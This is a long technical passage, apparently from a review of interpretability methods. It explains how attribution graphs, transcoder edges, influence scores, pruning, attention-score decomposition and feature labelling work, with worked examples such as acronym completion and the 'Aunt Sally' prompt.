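A feature is active only if this sum exceeds its threshold. Suppose a feature has a threshold of 2 and receives 3 from a feature at one word, 1.5 from a feature at another, −1 from a third and 0.5 from an error. Its input is 4, which is above the threshold, so its activation is also 4. Without the contribution of 3, the input would be 1, which is below the threshold, so the activation would be 0. The edges therefore add up exactly to the activation on this prompt, but predicting the effect of a change requires applying the threshold again.

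### What an edge measures

In slightly rearranged notation, the edge from a feature $s$ in layer $\ell_s$ to a feature $t$ in layer $\ell_t$ is

$$c_{s\to t}=a_s\sum_{\ell=\ell_s}^{\ell_t-1} w_t\cdot\big(M_\ell\,d_s^{\,\ell}\big)$$

- $a_s$ is the activation of the source feature on this prompt.
- $d_s^{\,\ell}$ is the decoder vector with which the source writes to the MLP output of layer $\ell$. The sum collects everything the source writes before the target's layer reads the residual stream.
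- $M_\ell$ carries that vector from the source's position to the target's position and layer. It adds up all the routes through attention heads and along the residual stream. A step along the residual stream leaves the vector as it is. A step through a head multiplies it by the attention weight and by a matrix, usually called the OV matrix, that determines what the head copies.
- $w_t$ is the target's encoder vector, so the dot product measures how strongly the target responds to what arrives.

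If both features are at the same position and only the residual stream connects them, $M_\ell$ has no effect apart from the fixed divisor. The edge is then the activation times a dot product of trained weights, as in the formula for ordinary transcoders. If the features are at different positions, the edge also depends on attention. Suppose a feature at "Digital" has an activation of 5, and one head carries its decoder vector to the last position with an attention weight of 0.6. If the transformed vector has a dot product of 0.8 with the target's encoder vector, the edge is 5 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 2.4. The 0.8 comes from trained weights and is the same for any prompt, while the 5 and the 0.6 depend on the prompt. The formula doesn't explain why the attention weight is 0.6, and the next section covers where attention weights come from.

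Edges from tokens and errors have the same form, with the token's vector or the error vector replacing the scaled decoder vector. For an edge into an output token, the token's row of the unembedding matrix replaces $w_t$. Error nodes have no incoming edges, so a path traced back to one stops there without reaching a word of the prompt.

Computing the graph takes one backward pass for each target node. The pass starts from the target's encoder vector and goes back through the fixed attention weights and the residual stream, but not through the MLP layers. Taking the dot product of the result with each earlier decoder vector then gives all the edges into that target. The amount of computation grows in proportion to the number of active features. For long prompts, Ameisen and colleagues sometimes start from the output tokens and work backwards through the most influential features first, so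 they can stop before computing the whole graph.

### How a small model completed an acronym

Ameisen and colleagues demonstrate the method on an 18-layer research model. They gave it the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" and it continued with "DAG". The group is fictional, so the model can't have memorised the acronym. (The tokenizer represents capitals with a separate "Caps Lock" token, so the predicted token is really "dag", a single token.)

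Three main paths lead to the output, one each from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Each starts with features that respond to the word itself. Three features respond to "Digital" in different cases and contexts. All three have positive edges to the same later features, and Ameisen and colleagues treat them as one unit. Attention heads carry information from the word to the last position, where it activates what Ameisen and colleagues call "say" features, which promote outputs with the right letter in the right place. "Say D_" promotes tokens that start with D, and "say _A" promotes tokens with A as the second letter. The "say" features for single letters feed others such as "say DA_" and "say DAG", and these raise the logit of "DAG". The features for "Analytics" contribute mostly through "say _A", "say DA_" and "say DAG", which are all in layer 13 or later.

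Each group of features also has a direct edge to the output. These edges represent information that attention heads carry to the last position and that no later MLP feature processes. The graph therefore contains both a path that assembles the letters step by step and weaker direct contributions to the output that skip those steps.

Two other groups of features help explain why the model writes an acronym at all and why its output doesn't begin with another N, which the three words don't account for. One group responds to being inside an acronym, and the other responds to an N at the start of one. Both have positive edges to the output.

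"National" has almost no influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the word mainly affects which positions the attention heads attend to, which the graph treats as given. This would make sense because the model has to determine that the N in the prompt already covers "National" and that "Digital" comes next. But the graph would look the same if the model ignored "National" because its N was already in the prompt, so a small influence score can't distinguish a word that directs attention from one that doesn't matter.

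### Adding up all the paths

An edge covers only one step, and a word usually affects the output through many chains of features. To rank nodes by their total importance, Ameisen and colleagues compute what they call indirect influence. They take the absolute value of every edge and divide by the total for the target, so that the shares coming into each node sum to 1:

$$A_{ts}=\frac{|c_{s\to t}|}{\sum_{s'}|c_{s'\to t}|}$$

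The strength of a path is the product of the shares along it, and the influence of one node on another is the sum of the strengths of all the paths between them.

Consider an output that takes 0.75 of its input from feature F1 and 0.25 from feature F2. F1 takes 0.8 from word 1 and 0.2 from an error node. F2 takes 0.5 from word 2 and 0.5 from the same error node. Four paths reach the output from the bottom of the graph:

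| Path | Strength |
|---|---|
| word 1 → F1 → output | 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6 |
| word 2 → F2 → output | 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125 |
| error → F1 → output | 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.15 |
| error → F2 → output | 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125 |

Word 1 has an influence of 0.6, word 2 has 0.125, and the error has 0.15 + 0.125 = 0.275. These add up to 1 because the shares of each node's sources add up to 1. We get the same numbers from a random walk that starts at the output and steps backwards, choosing each source with a probability equal to its share. We end at word 1 in 60 percent of walks and at the error in 27.5 percent.

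With thousands of nodes, nobody could list the paths. But the matrix $A$ contains all the one-step shares, $A^2$ sums the strengths of all two-step paths, $A^3$ those of three-step paths, and so on. The total is

$$B=A+A^2+A^3+\cdots=(I-A)^{-1}-I$$

The series ends because edges only run from earlier layers to later ones. In the example, $A^3$ is already zero. The row of $B$ for the output contains the numbers from the table, and 0.75 for F1 and 0.25 for F2. If a graph has several output tokens, Ameisen and colleagues average the tokens' rows, weighting each row by its token's probability.

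Separating the series by power shows how long the paths are. In a comparison by Ameisen and colleagues, the average path from a word to the output had 2.3 steps with a cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with a separate transcoder for each layer. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders produced a path of seven consecutive Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer transcoder reduced to features in layer 1. With separate transcoders, Copenhagen features also activate a Denmark feature, and the two kinds then reinforce each other over several layers. The cross-layer graph is shorter and easier to read, but it omits this interaction, which may occur in the original model.

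Taking absolute values discards the sign of each contribution. A feature that receives +10 from one word and −9 from another has a net input of 1. The two words get almost equal shares, 0.53 and 0.47, although one activates the feature and the other suppresses it. Taking absolute values also hides cancellation between paths. If a word feeds two features equally, and one raises the output's logit by 2 while the other lowers it by 2, the word has no net effect. Its influence is still 1 if nothing else feeds those features.

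The influence calculation counts positive and negative edges in the same way, and negative edges are common enough for this to matter. When the 18-layer model completed "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball", the features related to basketball had positive edges to the "basketball" logit and negative edges to the "football" logit. Ameisen and colleagues mention setting negative edges to zero as an alternative, but then a word that only suppresses other nodes would get no influence. The graph still includes the signs of the edges, so influence is best used to choose which nodes to look at, and the signs to work out what those nodes do.

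On 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature and measured the change in the model's output distribution. Even without signs, influence predicted the size of the change better than a feature's direct edge to the output did. In a similar comparison, direct edges did better than activation alone.

### Pruning the graph

A cross-layer transcoder has on the order of a hundred active features per token, and the graph for a short prompt can contain millions of edges. Ameisen and colleagues therefore prune the graph. They first keep the most influential nodes, enough to account for 80 percent of the total influence on the output. Then they score each remaining edge by its share of the target node's input, multiplied by that node's influence, and keep the top-scoring edges that make up 98 percent of the total score. This typically leaves about a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500.

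We can apply the node step to the small example. F1 has an influence of 0.75, word 1 has 0.6, the error 0.275, F2 0.25 and word 2 0.125, for a total of 2. The total exceeds 1 because a feature and the word behind it both count. F1 and word 1 make up 67.5 percent of the total, and adding the error would bring this to 81 percent, so a threshold of 0.8 keeps only F1 and word 1. The pruned explanation, "word 1 → F1 → output", is correct but leaves out a feature that supplied a quarter of the output's input. A threshold of 0.95 also keeps F2 and the error but drops word 2. The graph would then show an error as F2's only source, although half of F2's input came from word 2.

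Ameisen and colleagues show the trade-off by pruning the graph for another acronym prompt at four thresholds. They define completeness as the share of the inputs to important nodes that the graph accounts for, counting pruned nodes as errors.

| Node threshold | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 27 | 0.58 |

Going from 27 to 55 nodes adds 0.12 to completeness, the next 82 nodes add 0.13, and the 99 after that add only 0.04. The default threshold looks like a reasonable compromise between coverage and the time it takes to read a graph, but Ameisen and colleagues say they chose it by hand and call it arbitrary. Researchers should state the threshold with any pruned graph, because a word missing at 0.8 may be present at 0.95.

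Training the transcoder to activate fewer features can also make the graph sparser. Lindsey and colleagues tried different mixtures of this and pruning on GPT-2 and found that combining them worked better than relying entirely on either. They recommend training a transcoder with about five to ten times as many active features as the final graph should have, then pruning the graph to the desired size.

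### Circuits from sparse autoencoders

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) connected SAE features into circuits in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, a year before attribution graphs. They usually built one circuit for a whole set of prompts. They trained SAEs on the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream in every layer of Pythia-70M. They kept the SAEs' reconstruction errors as nodes, as Ameisen and colleagues later did. These errors accounted for 1 to 15 percent of the variance.

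Their main task was subject–verb agreement. They used pairs of prompts that differ only in whether the subject is singular or plural, such as "The teacher" and "The teachers", and the target was the difference between the log-probabilities of "are" and "is". They scored each feature's effect on this target, using the feature's value on the other prompt as the baseline. They used integrated gradients because a simple gradient underestimated the effects in the first MLP layer and the early residual stream. They averaged the effects over all the pairs, kept the nodes above a threshold, and estimated and filtered the edges in a similar way.

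Each edge between SAE features is a gradient-based approximation, because the signal between them passes through the model's real MLP layers. The edges in an attribution graph are exact, but only for the local replacement model.

To test a circuit, Marks and colleagues set every node outside it to its average value and measured how much of the model's preference for the correct verb survived, on a scale from 0 for no circuit to 1 for the full model. Feature circuits with fewer than 100 nodes recovered more than half of the preference, while neuron circuits needed about 1,500 nodes to do the same. In the reverse test, ablating a few feature nodes destroyed the model's performance, while doing so with neurons required ablating hundreds.

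The comparison is somewhat biased towards features. An error node counts as one node but contains a whole vector, and performance dropped badly when Marks and colleagues removed the errors in the residual stream. They also started measuring at layer 2, because earlier layers mostly handle specific words and the test sentences contained different words. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) cites a more recent finding that circuits over MLP activations can be as sparse as those made from SAE features. The results may disagree because Marks and colleagues count any single coordinate of the residual stream or of a layer's output as a neuron, and the activations inside an MLP layer may well be better units.

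Marks and colleagues also studied sentences in which a relative clause separates the subject from its verb, such as "The athlete that the managers like". They raised the threshold until the circuit was small enough to annotate by hand. It had 86 nodes and two pathways. In one, features detect whether the main subject is singular or plural and promote matching verbs generally. In the other, features that mark the boundary of the clause help move this information to the end of the clause, where the model has to predict the verb. The circuit overlapped heavily with the one for prepositional phrases, as in "The secretaries near the cars", so the model seems to treat the two structures alike.

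This account is clear and plausible, but the 86 nodes recovered only 0.21 of the model's performance, so most of the behaviour lies outside the circuit that people could read. Agreement across a relative clause is presumably harder to capture with few nodes than the four sentence types are on average.

### Following paths greedily

Dunefsky and colleagues computed edges between transcoder features before Ameisen and colleagues did. They used a separate transcoder for each layer and also treated attention patterns as fixed. They searched for paths greedily. Starting from one feature, they kept only the earlier features, tokens and attention heads that contributed most to it, then repeated the step for each one they had kept. They combined the resulting paths into a circuit.

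A greedy search examines only a small part of the graph, but it can miss a source that contributes a little to many features. Such a source never makes the shortlist, even though its total influence may be large. Summing over all paths before pruning avoids this. Ameisen and colleagues list this more global pruning, cross-layer features and error nodes among the differences from the earlier work.

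Dunefsky and colleagues tried to show that paths can lead back to the words of a prompt the researcher hasn't read. They picked a random feature in layer 8 of GPT-2 Small and traced its inputs on such a prompt. To identify the features at the bottom of each path, they multiplied the model's token vectors by each feature's encoder vector and looked at the highest-scoring tokens. These suggested a semicolon at the feature's own position, and an opening bracket, a surname and a year such as 1971 at earlier positions. They concluded that the feature responds to semicolons in academic citations, and only then looked at the text. The top example was "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)".

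This is better evidence than most case studies because the researchers couldn't see the text, so they couldn't have filtered out any spurious paths by comparing them with it. But the trace only explains why a feature was active. Explaining a next-token prediction would also require tracing the steps from that feature to the output.

### One prompt or a whole task

An attribution graph records what happened on one prompt. Lindsey and colleagues call such graphs "execution traces" and distinguish them from general algorithms. A graph can show how a model added 57 and 39, but it doesn't directly show how the model adds any two numbers. Similarly, the model may not use the features in the "DAG" graph for a four-letter acronym.

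Averaging a task's circuit over many prompts makes researchers less likely to mistake a peculiarity of one sentence for a general mechanism, but it can also combine mechanisms that never work together. Marks and colleagues found an example when they grouped text automatically by the model's internal behaviour and computed a circuit for each group. One group seemed to contain a single behaviour, predicting "to" before a verb, but its circuit included two separate features that could each promote "to". One was active on words such as verbs that take an infinitive, and the other on the objects of verbs and prepositions. To explain one of those predictions, a reader would still have to find out which feature was responsible.

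The "greater-than" task shows how the two kinds of analysis can support each other. Given "The war lasted from 1737 to 17", GPT-2 Small should continue with a number above 37. Dunefsky and colleagues began with a single prompt, whose main paths ran from early features through one attention head in layer 9 to MLP features in layer 10. They then ran all 100 prompts of this form and examined the layer-10 features whose activations varied most. The top features were active for years in a certain range and raised the logits of later years. When they kept only the most variable features or neurons in that layer and ablated the rest, the model performed better with features than with neurons as long as they kept fewer than 24. The 24th feature hurt performance because it raised the logits of all the years about equally, which a graph for one prompt could not have shown.

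Lindsey and colleagues report that the interpretability company Goodfire later used a cross-layer transcoder on one prompt of this kind, with the year 1711, and got a different result. Many of the features it found apply only to a narrow range of years. One was active when the year ended in a number close to 11, and another promoted even numbers after odd ones, which doesn't help with the task. Sparse training probably favours such specialised features. Studying many prompts together might reveal a simpler rule, or the model might really use a collection of narrow ones.

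Another route to a general account is to examine the weights between features, which are dot products between decoder and encoder vectors and don't depend on the prompt. But all features share one residual stream, so even features that are never active together can have a large weight between them, a problem Ameisen and colleagues call interference. They checked a sample of features against about 150 million tokens of text and found that a significant proportion of even the largest positive weights connected features that were never active at the same time. Ranking connections by how often both features are active gives more sensible lists, but some tiny weights also rank highly. The approach worked best on a narrow set of prompts. When they restricted it to features active on two-digit additions, most of the connections made sense.

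Merging graphs from several prompts is also difficult, because the same step can involve different features in different prompts. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Hanna and colleagues say that combining single-prompt circuits into one mechanism is an unsolved problem.

### Making a graph

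The circuit-tracer library by Hanna and colleagues carries out the steps above. The user loads a model and its transcoders and supplies a prompt. The library selects the ten most likely next tokens, or fewer if a smaller set covers 95 percent of the probability, and computes all the edges leading to them. Users can choose another target instead, such as the difference between two logits. After pruning, the graph opens in a browser, where clicking a node shows its strongest inputs and outputs and the texts that activate it most. Users can label nodes, group them and save the result. They can also change a feature's activation and rerun the model to test their interpretation.

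A small model such as Gemma-2 2B runs on a free cloud GPU with 15 gigabytes of memory, and Hanna and colleagues recommend up to 40 gigabytes for larger models. Neuronpedia covers Gemma-2 2B and Qwen-3 4B. Marks and colleagues published code for SAE circuits, but it lacks interactive labelling.

Later documentation for the library, which credits Hanna and colleagues, lists added support for the Gemma 3 models and a cross-layer transcoder for GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, so cross-layer graphs of open models are no longer limited to models of about two billion parameters. Long prompts are still a problem because the number of active features grows with every token. By default, the library includes at most 7,500 feature nodes in a graph.

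Hanna and colleagues used the library on the Dallas prompt. In the graph for Gemma-2 2B, features for Dallas lead to features for Texas, which combine with features for capital cities to promote "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues point out that the graph also contains shortcuts from "Dallas" to "Austin" that bypass Texas. The model therefore appears both to reason through the state and to associate the two Texan cities directly.

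## Explaining where attention looks

Attribution graphs hold attention weights fixed, so they show what attention heads carried between positions, but not why the heads attended where they did. This omission hardly matters for many predictions, but Ameisen and colleagues call their graphs "essentially useless" when most of the computation is in choosing where to attend.

### Two graphs that miss the main step

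Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". In the graph, features for the token "Sally" have direct edges to the "Sally" logit and to features that promote "Sally". This shows that the model copied a name from earlier in the prompt, but not why it copied "Sally" rather than another word. The reason is that "Sally" came right after "Aunt", which is also the last word of the prompt. Attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it are called induction heads. Researchers had already explained how they work in models with two attention layers and no MLPs, so Ameisen and colleagues admit that their graph could count as a step backwards.

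The second prompt is a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, with options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. Haiku answers "B". In the graph, the answer comes mainly from a feature active on tokens following "(b)", along with a direct path from the letter itself. The graph doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct. Ameisen and colleagues searched manually and found three features that seem to be active on the correct option in multiple-choice questions, and interventions showed that the answer depends on them. They suspected that heads at the last position attend to the correct option and copy the letter stored there. But the model might instead tag "B" and "1945" as belonging together and attend directly to the letter. A graph with fixed attention can't distinguish these two mechanisms.

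Researchers still fix attention patterns when they build graphs. *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* (2026) does this for models that answer questions from retrieved documents, even though why the model attends to one passage rather than another is presumably a large part of what needs explaining.

### Splitting an attention score

An attention head computes a score for each earlier position and turns the scores into weights. It multiplies the residual stream $x_q$ at the current position by a matrix $W_Q$ to get a query vector, and the residual stream $x_k$ at an earlier position by a matrix $W_K$ to get a key vector. The score is their dot product:

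$$S_{qk}=(W_Q\,x_q)\cdot(W_K\,x_k)=x_q^{\mathsf T}\,W\,x_k,\qquad W=W_Q^{\mathsf T}W_K$$

(We can absorb the normalisation divisors and a constant scaling factor into the other terms.) A softmax over positions then gives the attention weights:

$$\alpha_{qk}=\frac{e^{S_{qk}}}{\sum_{k'}e^{S_{qk'}}},\qquad\text{so}\qquad \ln\frac{\alpha_{qk}}{\alpha_{qk'}}=S_{qk}-S_{qk'}$$

The score is linear in $x_q$ if $x_k$ stays fixed, and the other way round. If we write both vectors as sums of SAE features, $x=b+\sum_i f_i\,d_i+\varepsilon$, we can multiply out the product:

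$$S_{qk}=\sum_{i,j} f_i(x_q)\,f_j(x_k)\,d_i^{\mathsf T}Wd_j+\sum_i f_i(x_q)\,d_i^{\mathsf T}Wb+\sum_j f_j(x_k)\,b^{\mathsf T}Wd_j+b^{\mathsf T}Wb+E$$

The first sum has one term for each pair of a query-side feature and a key-side feature. The next three terms involve the bias $b$, and $E$ is the sum of all terms that contain a reconstruction error. Together, the terms add up exactly to the score. As with transcoder edges, the activations depend on the prompt, while $d_i^{\mathsf T}Wd_j$ depends only on trained weights.

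An invented example shows how to read the result. One head at the second "Aunt" compares two earlier positions.

| Term | At "Sally" | At "sad" |
|---|---|---|
| Query feature for aunts' names × key feature for aunts' names | 3 | 0 |
| Query bias × key feature for names in general | 1.5 | 0 |
| Query features × key bias | 2 | 2 |
| Error terms | −0.5 | 0 |
| Score | 6 | 2 |

The scores differ by 4, so the head gives "Sally" about 55 times as much weight as "sad". Without the first term, the ratio would fall to 2.7. The third term is at least half as large as the score at "sad", but it is the same at both positions, so it doesn't affect the ratio. The query bias in the second row does affect the ratio. It represents a preference for names that doesn't depend on the current token.

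With 100 active features at each position, the first sum has 100 × 100 = 10,000 terms for one head and one pair of positions. A head at the 15th token of a prompt compares 15 positions, which makes 150,000 terms. Most are probably close to zero. *Decomposing the QK circuit with Bilinear Sparse Dictionary Learning* shortens the list by learning separate features for queries and keys, together with a mask that keeps only the pairs that matter.

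### Finding the heads behind an edge

Most attention patterns in a model may have no effect on the prediction, so Kamath and colleagues first work out which heads carried each edge of the graph instead of explaining every pattern. This is difficult with transcoders because their features can be many layers apart. In a model with 12 heads per layer, there are 13 × 13 × 13 = 2,197 routes through three layers, since a route can use any one of the heads in a layer or bypass them all. Routes can also pass through different token positions, which increases the number further.

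They avoid the problem by training an SAE on the residual stream at every layer and computing edges only between neighbouring layers, so that no edge can pass through two heads in a row. For a source feature $s$ and a target feature $t$, the part of the edge that goes through attention is

$$\sum_h f_s\,f_t\,\big(d_t\cdot O_hV_h\,d_s\big)\,\alpha_h$$

where $O_hV_h$ is the OV matrix of head $h$ and $\alpha_h$ is its attention weight from the target's position to the source's. Each term is called a head loading. Suppose the source has an activation of 5 and the target 2. A head with an attention weight of 0.6 and a dot product of 0.8 has a loading of 5 × 2 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 4.8. Another head might have a higher attention weight, 0.9, but a dot product of only 0.05, which gives it a loading of 0.45. A reader would look up the feature pairs for the first head and could ignore the second.

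However, this design puts the model's own MLP layers back in the graph, so edges through them are again gradient estimates, as in Marks and colleagues' circuits, and may hold only for the prompt studied. Kamath and colleagues also tried keeping transcoders and adding SAEs on the attention outputs, or replacing the attention layers altogether. In both cases, errors accumulated across layers until error nodes dominated the attributions.

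### What the feature pairs revealed

For the "Aunt Sally" prompt, Kamath and colleagues found a small set of heads that carry "Sally" to the last position. These heads attend to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. Features for aunts' and uncles' names are active at "Sally" because other heads attend from "Sally" to the preceding "Aunt" in an earlier step. In that step, query features for first names match key features for titles such as "Mr." and "Aunt".

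To test this, Kamath and colleagues scaled the features for aunts' and uncles' names at "Sally", but only where the chosen heads compute their attention scores. Removing these features stopped the model from repeating "Sally", and it predicted common names for aunts instead. The experiment required changing roughly 3 to 10 percent of all heads. Fewer than half as many were needed when the other heads' attention was kept fixed, so they suspect that heads in later layers start attending to "Sally" when earlier ones stop.

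Replacing "Aunt Sally" with "Aunt Mary Sue", and ending the prompt with "Aunt Mary", revealed two matches. A query feature for "Mary" matched a key feature for the token after "Mary", and features for aunts' and uncles' names matched each other. Pairs that combined a feature from each match contributed little. Explaining the pattern only as "the head attends to the word after Mary" would be correct but incomplete.

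In the World War II question, the heads matched "correct answer" features on the key side with both the query bias and query features for multiple-choice questions. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes the query feature as "about to say an answer to a multiple choice question". The heads seem to attend to correct answers generally, and more strongly when the model has to give one. Kamath and colleagues tested this by weakening the "correct answer" features on option B and adding them to A or C, and report that the results confirmed the mechanism.

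This supports the earlier guess about how the letter gets copied but only partly explains how the model identifies the correct year. The "correct answer" features receive input from features for 1945 as the end of the war and from features for the end of the war in the question. Error nodes hide how information moves between these two groups of features, so the trace stops just before the model identifies the correct year.

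Attention can also determine an answer when the features being carried are much the same. Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether the color of a banana is yellow, and "No" when asked whether it is red. In both cases, features on "banana" feed a later feature that determines the answer, and Kamath and colleagues could find nothing in those "banana" features to explain the difference. Instead, they found that different heads attend from the color to "banana" in each case. What they call concordance heads do so when the two fit together, and discordance heads do so when they don't. Yellow and banana features together raise the concordance heads' scores and lower the discordance heads' scores, while red and banana features do the reverse.

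Adding a "red" feature and suppressing a "yellow" one on the query side of these heads changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". Scaling up the output of a single head could also change it. The same heads distinguished "18+5=23" from "18+6=23", where features for numbers at intervals of 5 interacted with features for the second number being added. Kamath and colleagues found no clear sign in either example that the model first computes the right answer and then compares it with the one given. This finding is less certain than the role of the heads, because the computation could be in the part of the activations that the features don't reconstruct.

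### What a list of pairs leaves out

An attention weight depends on the scores at all positions, but the list of pairs explains only one score at a time. A head may attend to "Sally" partly because something lowers the scores of other words. Kamath and colleagues can compute those scores too, including the negative terms, but have no automatic way to pick out the important ones. In many models, features alone don't determine the score, because rotary embeddings make the matrix $W$ depend on the positions of the two tokens. If a prompt mentions several aunts, the model should presumably attend to the most recent, but Kamath and colleagues did not study how it does so.

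Feature pairs also describe one prompt at a time, which can be misleading. Luger and colleagues used HeadVis, their tool for inspecting attention heads, to examine a head that attends between the two tokens of a year, such as "1" and "776" in 1776. On individual examples, the attributions paired a feature for "1" with a feature for the three digits that follow, which suggests a rule for all years from 1000 to 1999. When they varied the year, the head attended strongly only up to 1986. The same head also connects the pieces of long words and links one line break to an earlier one.

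Luger and colleagues had more success explaining an odd case in a text about a trip to Zambia, where a head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the "a" in "we've had a real laugh". The strongest feature pair was an Ivory Coast feature on the query side and a Zambia feature on the key side. An earlier head had attended from "a" to the name of a Zambian charity and written Zambia features at "a". When the researchers changed "Ivory Coast" to "Zambia", the attention weight dropped from 0.87 to 0.08.

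This fits a broader pattern in which the head tends not to link places that belong together. In 98 percent of 185 sentences listing four cities from a country and one foreign city, the country's name attended most to the foreign city. But with 51 other African countries in place of Ivory Coast, the median attention weight was only 0.27. The pattern therefore better explains the weak attention from "Zambia" to "a" than the strong attention from "Ivory" to "a".

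A single attention behaviour may also be spread over several heads, which makes it harder to explain. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calls this attention superposition, by analogy with superposition in neurons. Each head contributes part of the behaviour while also doing unrelated work, so its list of pairs can omit some that are involved in the behaviour and include others that are not.

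### Finding better units for attention

One response is to look for directions in the query and key vectors instead of listing pairs of SAE features. *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models* (Franco and Crovella, 2025) identifies low-dimensional signals, written by earlier components, that cause a head to attend to a particular token. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) splits the space in which queries and keys interact into a few interpretable components. In large language models, it finds components for categories of meaning and for binding, which is how a model tracks which items belong together. Binding is also the rival explanation for the multiple-choice answer.

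He and colleagues replace the attention layer itself, much as a transcoder replaces an MLP layer. Their Low-Rank Sparse Attention, or Lorsa, has thousands of small heads that learn to reproduce the layer's output. Each one reads a single number from every earlier token and writes along a single direction. Its activation at position $i$ is

$$z_i=\sum_{j\le i}\alpha_{ij}\,(w_v\cdot x_j)$$

where $w_v$ is the direction it reads, so a researcher can see how much each earlier token contributed. For Pythia-160M, He and colleagues replaced the 12 heads in each layer with about 6,000, of which the 64 with the largest activations are active at each token. For Llama-3.1-8B, they went from 32 to about 32,000, with 128 active. The replacements have eight times as many parameters as the original attention layers.

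On automated readability scores in Pythia, Lorsa heads beat SAE features of attention outputs in 6 of 24 layer-by-layer comparisons, lost in 3 and tied in 15. About a quarter of the Lorsa heads corresponded to behaviour spread over several of the model's own heads. This is more direct evidence of attention superposition than single examples, but it depends on Lorsa having found the right units.

When Llama answers "36+62=", three of these smaller units, called Lorsa heads, carry information about the first number to the last position. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, one to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and one to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8. Together they identify 36, the only number that meets all three conditions. Three other heads identify 62 in the same way.

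However, Lorsa simplifies what a head carries more than how it chooses where to attend. Its heads share query and key weights in groups of 64 in Pythia and 128 in Llama, and its query and key vectors are as long as those in the original model. Shortening them made the replacement noticeably worse, which He and colleagues take as a sign that matching queries to keys involves several directions at once. Explaining a Lorsa head's attention still requires splitting its attention scores into feature pairs.

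Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* combines the two. Its graphs, based on work by the OpenMOSS team at Fudan University, contain transcoder features for the MLP layers and Lorsa heads for attention. Selecting a Lorsa head shows the query and key features that contributed most to its attention, both singly and in pairs. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) announced the tool in April, with the Dallas prompt as an example. The tool works on Qwen3-1.7B, while HeadVis has a public demonstration on Gemma 3 1B. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues had noted that nobody had yet reproduced the attention method on open models, and both tools fill that gap. The announcement includes no accuracy measurements, and Kamath and colleagues gave up on replacing attention layers because errors accumulated, so users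 should check how much of a graph comes from error nodes.

Another option is to train the model to attend to fewer positions. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) does this with GPT-2 and compares ten pruned attribution graphs from four kinds of task. The sparse model needed 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions and 3.4 times fewer heads than the original to account for 90 percent of the attribution. Pairs of positions with no attention between them contribute exactly zero, so the method can skip them. The traces are shorter, but they explain predictions by the retrained model, which may not attend to the same words for the same reasons as the original GPT-2.

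## Saying what each feature in a trace means

Training gives each feature a number and a direction but no name. The traces in the previous sections are readable because researchers labelled the nodes "Texas", "say _A" or "correct answer". These labels aren't used to compute the graph, so the explanation people read from it can be wrong even when every edge is exact.

### Where the names come from

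To label a feature, Ameisen and colleagues read the texts that activate it most strongly and some that activate it less. They also look at the tokens it promotes or suppresses through its direct connection to the output, and at the other features it connects to in the graph. Activating texts are most useful in early layers, where many features respond to a single word or a few related ones. Promoted tokens are most useful in late layers. Features in middle layers are more abstract and take more work to label. Ameisen and colleagues sometimes started from automatically generated labels but generally found human labels more reliable.

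The model's weights can suggest a label for a feature without any text. Liu and Deng project each feature's decoder vector onto the unembedding matrix, and also multiply its encoder vector by the model's token vectors to see which words activate it. In Llama-3.1-8B, encoder vectors often match a coherent group of words in the first layers but almost never do after the first third of the model. Decoder vectors become more informative with depth. Features in the middle of the model are therefore hard to label from weights alone, and many of the interesting steps in a trace happen there.

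### When inputs and outputs suggest different names

The texts that activate a feature and the tokens it promotes can suggest different names. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature that is active on text about competition in business and finance but promotes words about war. A reader who saw only the texts or only the tokens would misunderstand this feature, which promotes "war" in phrases like "trade war" and "bidding war".

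Gur-Arieh and colleagues had a language model write descriptions of each feature from three sources: texts that activate the feature, tokens its decoder vector points towards, and tokens whose logits change most when the feature's activation is raised on random prompts. They tested each description in two ways. In the input test, another model used the description to write five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. The description passed if the first five activated the feature more on average. In the output test, the researchers generated text with the feature raised, and with each of two random features raised instead. A language model had to pick the text that matched the description, so guessing would succeed a third of the time.

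Descriptions based on activating texts usually did better on the input test, and the other two kinds did better on the output test. For neurons in Llama-3.1 8B Instruct, 85.6 percent of the text-based descriptions passed the input test, compared with 71.2 percent of those based on the decoder's tokens. Combining the sources usually worked best on both tests, but output scores still reached only about 66 percent for residual-stream features and 45 to 50 percent for MLP features. Gur-Arieh and colleagues call the output test fairly noisy, so some of the failures may come from the test itself.

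They also compared text-based and token-based descriptions by hand for 100 SAE features from Gemma-2. The two descriptions were similar for 41 percent of the features. For 23 percent they covered different aspects that made sense together, and for another 23 percent the promoted tokens suggested a broader concept than the texts did. For the remaining 13 percent, the descriptions had no clear relation. One feature in layer 19 was active on text about political events and promoted words that refer to days, weeks and months. Since the comparison used only descriptions that had passed both tests, clear agreement is probably less common among features in general.

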